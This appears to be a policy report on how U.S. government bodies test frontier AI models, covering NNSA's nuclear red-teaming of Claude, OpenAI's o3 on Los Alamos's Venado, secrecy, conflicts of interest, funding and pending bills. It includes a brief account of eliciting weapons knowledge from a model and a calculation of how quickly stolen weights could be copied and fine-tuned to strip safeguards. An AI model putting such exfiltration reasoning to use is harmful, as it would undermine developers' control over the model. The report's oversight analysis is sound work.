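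According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, the company placed a copy of Claude in a Top Secret environment in 2024, where NNSA experts tried to draw dangerous nuclear information out of it. They later tested newer Claude models in NNSA's secure cloud. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish dangerous conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear medicine or power stations. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations, which was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

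NNSA was probably more independent than any other American tester in choosing its questions. It had knowledge that Anthropic lacked, and its own experts judged the answers. Anthropic still chose to take part and supplied the models. The public learned how well the classifier worked, but not the more important safety result, which is how much Claude knew about weapons before Anthropic installed the classifier.

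NNSA now has another place to do such work. In June 2026 it announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services as part of modernising its computer systems (NNSA, 2026). New models are easier to bring into a classified cloud than onto a supercomputer, but Amazon has an interest in the results because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

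Los Alamos has gone furthest in hosting a closed model on a DOE supercomputer. In January 2025 it announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move it to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists at the three NNSA weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, which give it about 2.5 exaflop/s of peak FP16 performance, a sixth of Frontier's.

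That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Venado moved to the secure network in August. Scientists now use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming and people quickly came to depend on it.

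The weights of o3 are on a government machine, so OpenAI can't withdraw them by closing an account. But the laboratory installed o3 for scientific work rather than for research on the model itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists uses that include research on the ageing of plutonium and on guardrails against biological threats. In their announcements, neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI mentions permission to fine-tune the model or record its activations.

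OpenAI also kept a role in choosing research questions. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, along with safety advice from its own researchers who hold security clearances. It did not say who would decide if the laboratory and the company disagreed. Some review is sensible for work on nuclear weapons, but a safety researcher would need freedom to try uses the company dislikes.

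OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together on safety. Los Alamos helped assess the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI worked with laboratory biologists to study whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI expected Venado to lead to wider cooperation on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The next table compares the main cases.

| Test or use | Who held the weights | Whose machine ran the model | What the public has |
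|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's tests of American models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A few reports from 2024 and a count of evaluations |
| CAISSI's test of DeepSeek models, 2025 | CAISSI, from a public download | CAISSI's | A full report |
| NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude | Copies in a secure cloud | NNSA's secure cloud | Anthropic's account of a classifier |
| Mythos test on classified systems, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Remarks by a senator and an unnamed official |
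| o3 on Venado | A copy at Los Alamos | Los Alamos's | Announcements and press reports, but no safety results |

### What it takes to host a closed model

Venado has plenty of memory for such a model. Eleven of its chips could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model in FP8, and the whole machine has room for about 200 copies. Security is much harder than memory. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and the company can't recall the copy. The 1,000 GB of weights would fit on one small drive. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, it would take

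8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A laboratory therefore has to control who can log in, who can read the files, what can leave the network and who can enter the room. A classified network with no internet connection already provides much of this control, which helps explain why OpenAI delivered its weights to Venado by hand. The drawback is that Los Alamos can get a newer model only if OpenAI delivers another set of weights.

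DOE's open-science machines are much less suitable. Researchers at companies and foreign universities can win time on Frontier, so a company would be putting its most valuable asset on a machine that its competitors use. Restrictions on foreign nationals can also be a problem. Finley reported that in June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under that order, an open laboratory with many foreign scientists could hardly have hosted either model without a separate, locked section with its own list of approved users.

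Storing model details on government systems also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold details of many companies' models. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the Energy Secretary and other officials to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI, so DOE already has a role in addressing this risk.

Legal terms can limit research as much as security measures do. Under the June order, access comes with requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Companies have good reasons for these requirements, since a report describing a model's design would help competitors. A safety team would also need written rights to fine-tune the model, record its activations, keep the same version for later tests, and publish after a fixed period for the company's comments.

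### What outside researchers lose

Secrecy hinders science even when it protects something important. When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, the move cut off research projects already running there, Vox reported. Partly for this reason, the laboratory planned two new machines, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

The main loss for safety research is that other scientists can't check classified tests. They can't repeat a test, look for errors in the grading or try the same questions on another model. Most academic safety researchers have no clearance, and many are not American. Under the June order, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a finding about one company's model may never reach its competitors, whose models could have the same fault.

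ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The comparison works for many AI tests, such as how often a model lies about its work. It works less well for tests of weapons knowledge, because a detailed report on which questions drew out useful answers would help someone build a weapon. Agencies could still publish the method, the number of attempts, the overall score and whether the developer fixed the problem. Anthropic's account of the nuclear classifier shows that the parties can release at least some numbers.

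### When the suppliers are also the subjects

DOE depends on the companies whose models its scientists would study. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's model. In December 2025 DOE signed agreements with 24 organisations to cooperate on the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft is also donating to Genesis, and AMD, Nvidia and Oracle are DOE's partners in its new AI machines. A laboratory that published a damaging report could lose a partner, or fear losing one.

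There is little public evidence that relying on companies for access has changed a finding, and secrecy would make such evidence hard to get. It is easier to show that access can be lost. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). If a powerful intelligence agency can lose access this way, so can a university group or a science laboratory.

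The dispute also shows that the government, like companies, can put pressure on testers. An administration in a dispute with Anthropic might prefer a harsh report on Anthropic's models and a gentle one on a favoured company's. Rules that protect testers only from companies would not solve this problem.

CAISI has its own conflict of interest because it tests companies' products while also helping to improve them and serving as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Chris Fall, its director at the time, described its work in May 2026 as "independent, rigorous measurement science" and said that the agreements helped it do more in the public interest. Without the companies' cooperation, its staff would not have seen unreleased models or versions without safeguards. That access is a fair defence of cooperation, but it doesn't explain why the centre can't report the results.

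Los Alamos defends its partnership in similar terms. Its director, Thom Mason, said the partnership lays the groundwork for more cooperation between government and industry and helps the country keep its lead in AI. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said scientific breakthroughs would take months instead of years. Neither man was answering a question about testing OpenAI's models. The arrangement is reasonable for a project meant to speed up weapons science, but it would be a poor one for judging whether o3 is safe.

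OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It might want a strong tester because it takes the risks seriously, or because federal approval would reassure customers. Either way, a larger public budget would make the centre less dependent on the companies' help.

DOE's own laboratories would still face these conflicts if they became assessors. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, the type of organisation that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, but the federation's examples work mainly for the defence and security agencies. A DOE laboratory that shares its newest machine with a chip maker, or runs a developer's model for its scientists, would need a separate testing group with its own budget.

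### Staff and money

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, ABC News reported. If each employee costs $250,000, including benefits and office costs, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic now spends about $10 million on computing and infrastructure roughly every two hours. Even small experiments would strain the centre if it had to pay commercial prices. The pretraining contract for *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, would have used a twentieth of CAISSI's annual budget.

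Public supercomputers could fix that part of the problem, because DOE doesn't charge for the machine time it awards for open research. Britain's AI Security Institute already has its own share of public machines such as Isambard-AI. CAISI would benefit from a similar arrangement with DOE, at least for open-weight models.

Hiring researchers is harder. The government's general pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised safety research jobs with base salaries of around $300,000 or more, and company staff can also receive shares. Companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, so it is hard to compare team sizes.

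DOE has plenty of scientists, but few of them specialise in AI safety. Los Alamos alone has about 18,000 employees, including people who know more about nuclear weapons than anyone at an AI company. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of its National Security AI Office, told Vox that he had never discussed with colleagues how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory was "not in a leadership role". The laboratories are well placed to test for nuclear and biological dangers, but to study deception or loss of control they would have to hire people with different training or bring them in from universities.

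### Bills that would change the terms

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would change DOE's role the most. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in DOE and bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. Companies would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

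The bill would settle the question of access, but its definition of an advanced model is already out of date. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover many more. The programme would also rely on classified testing, so outside researchers might learn little more than they do now. Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

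The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could work with the newest models on the companies' own computers, so the weights could stay there. But the evaluators would depend on the company's machines and on its engineers to explain them, so they would need clear rights to run their own tests and report what they found. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The draft and two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, none of which is law, would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, not in DOE, and let the government block dangerous models.

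The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give American researchers outside government time on public and donated computers. OpenAI contributed up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, so part of the safety work depended on a company's donation and used that company's models. Members of the House reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025, which would establish the resource in law. Permanent funding would let more university groups train and alter small models, but they would still have to ask companies for access to closed models.
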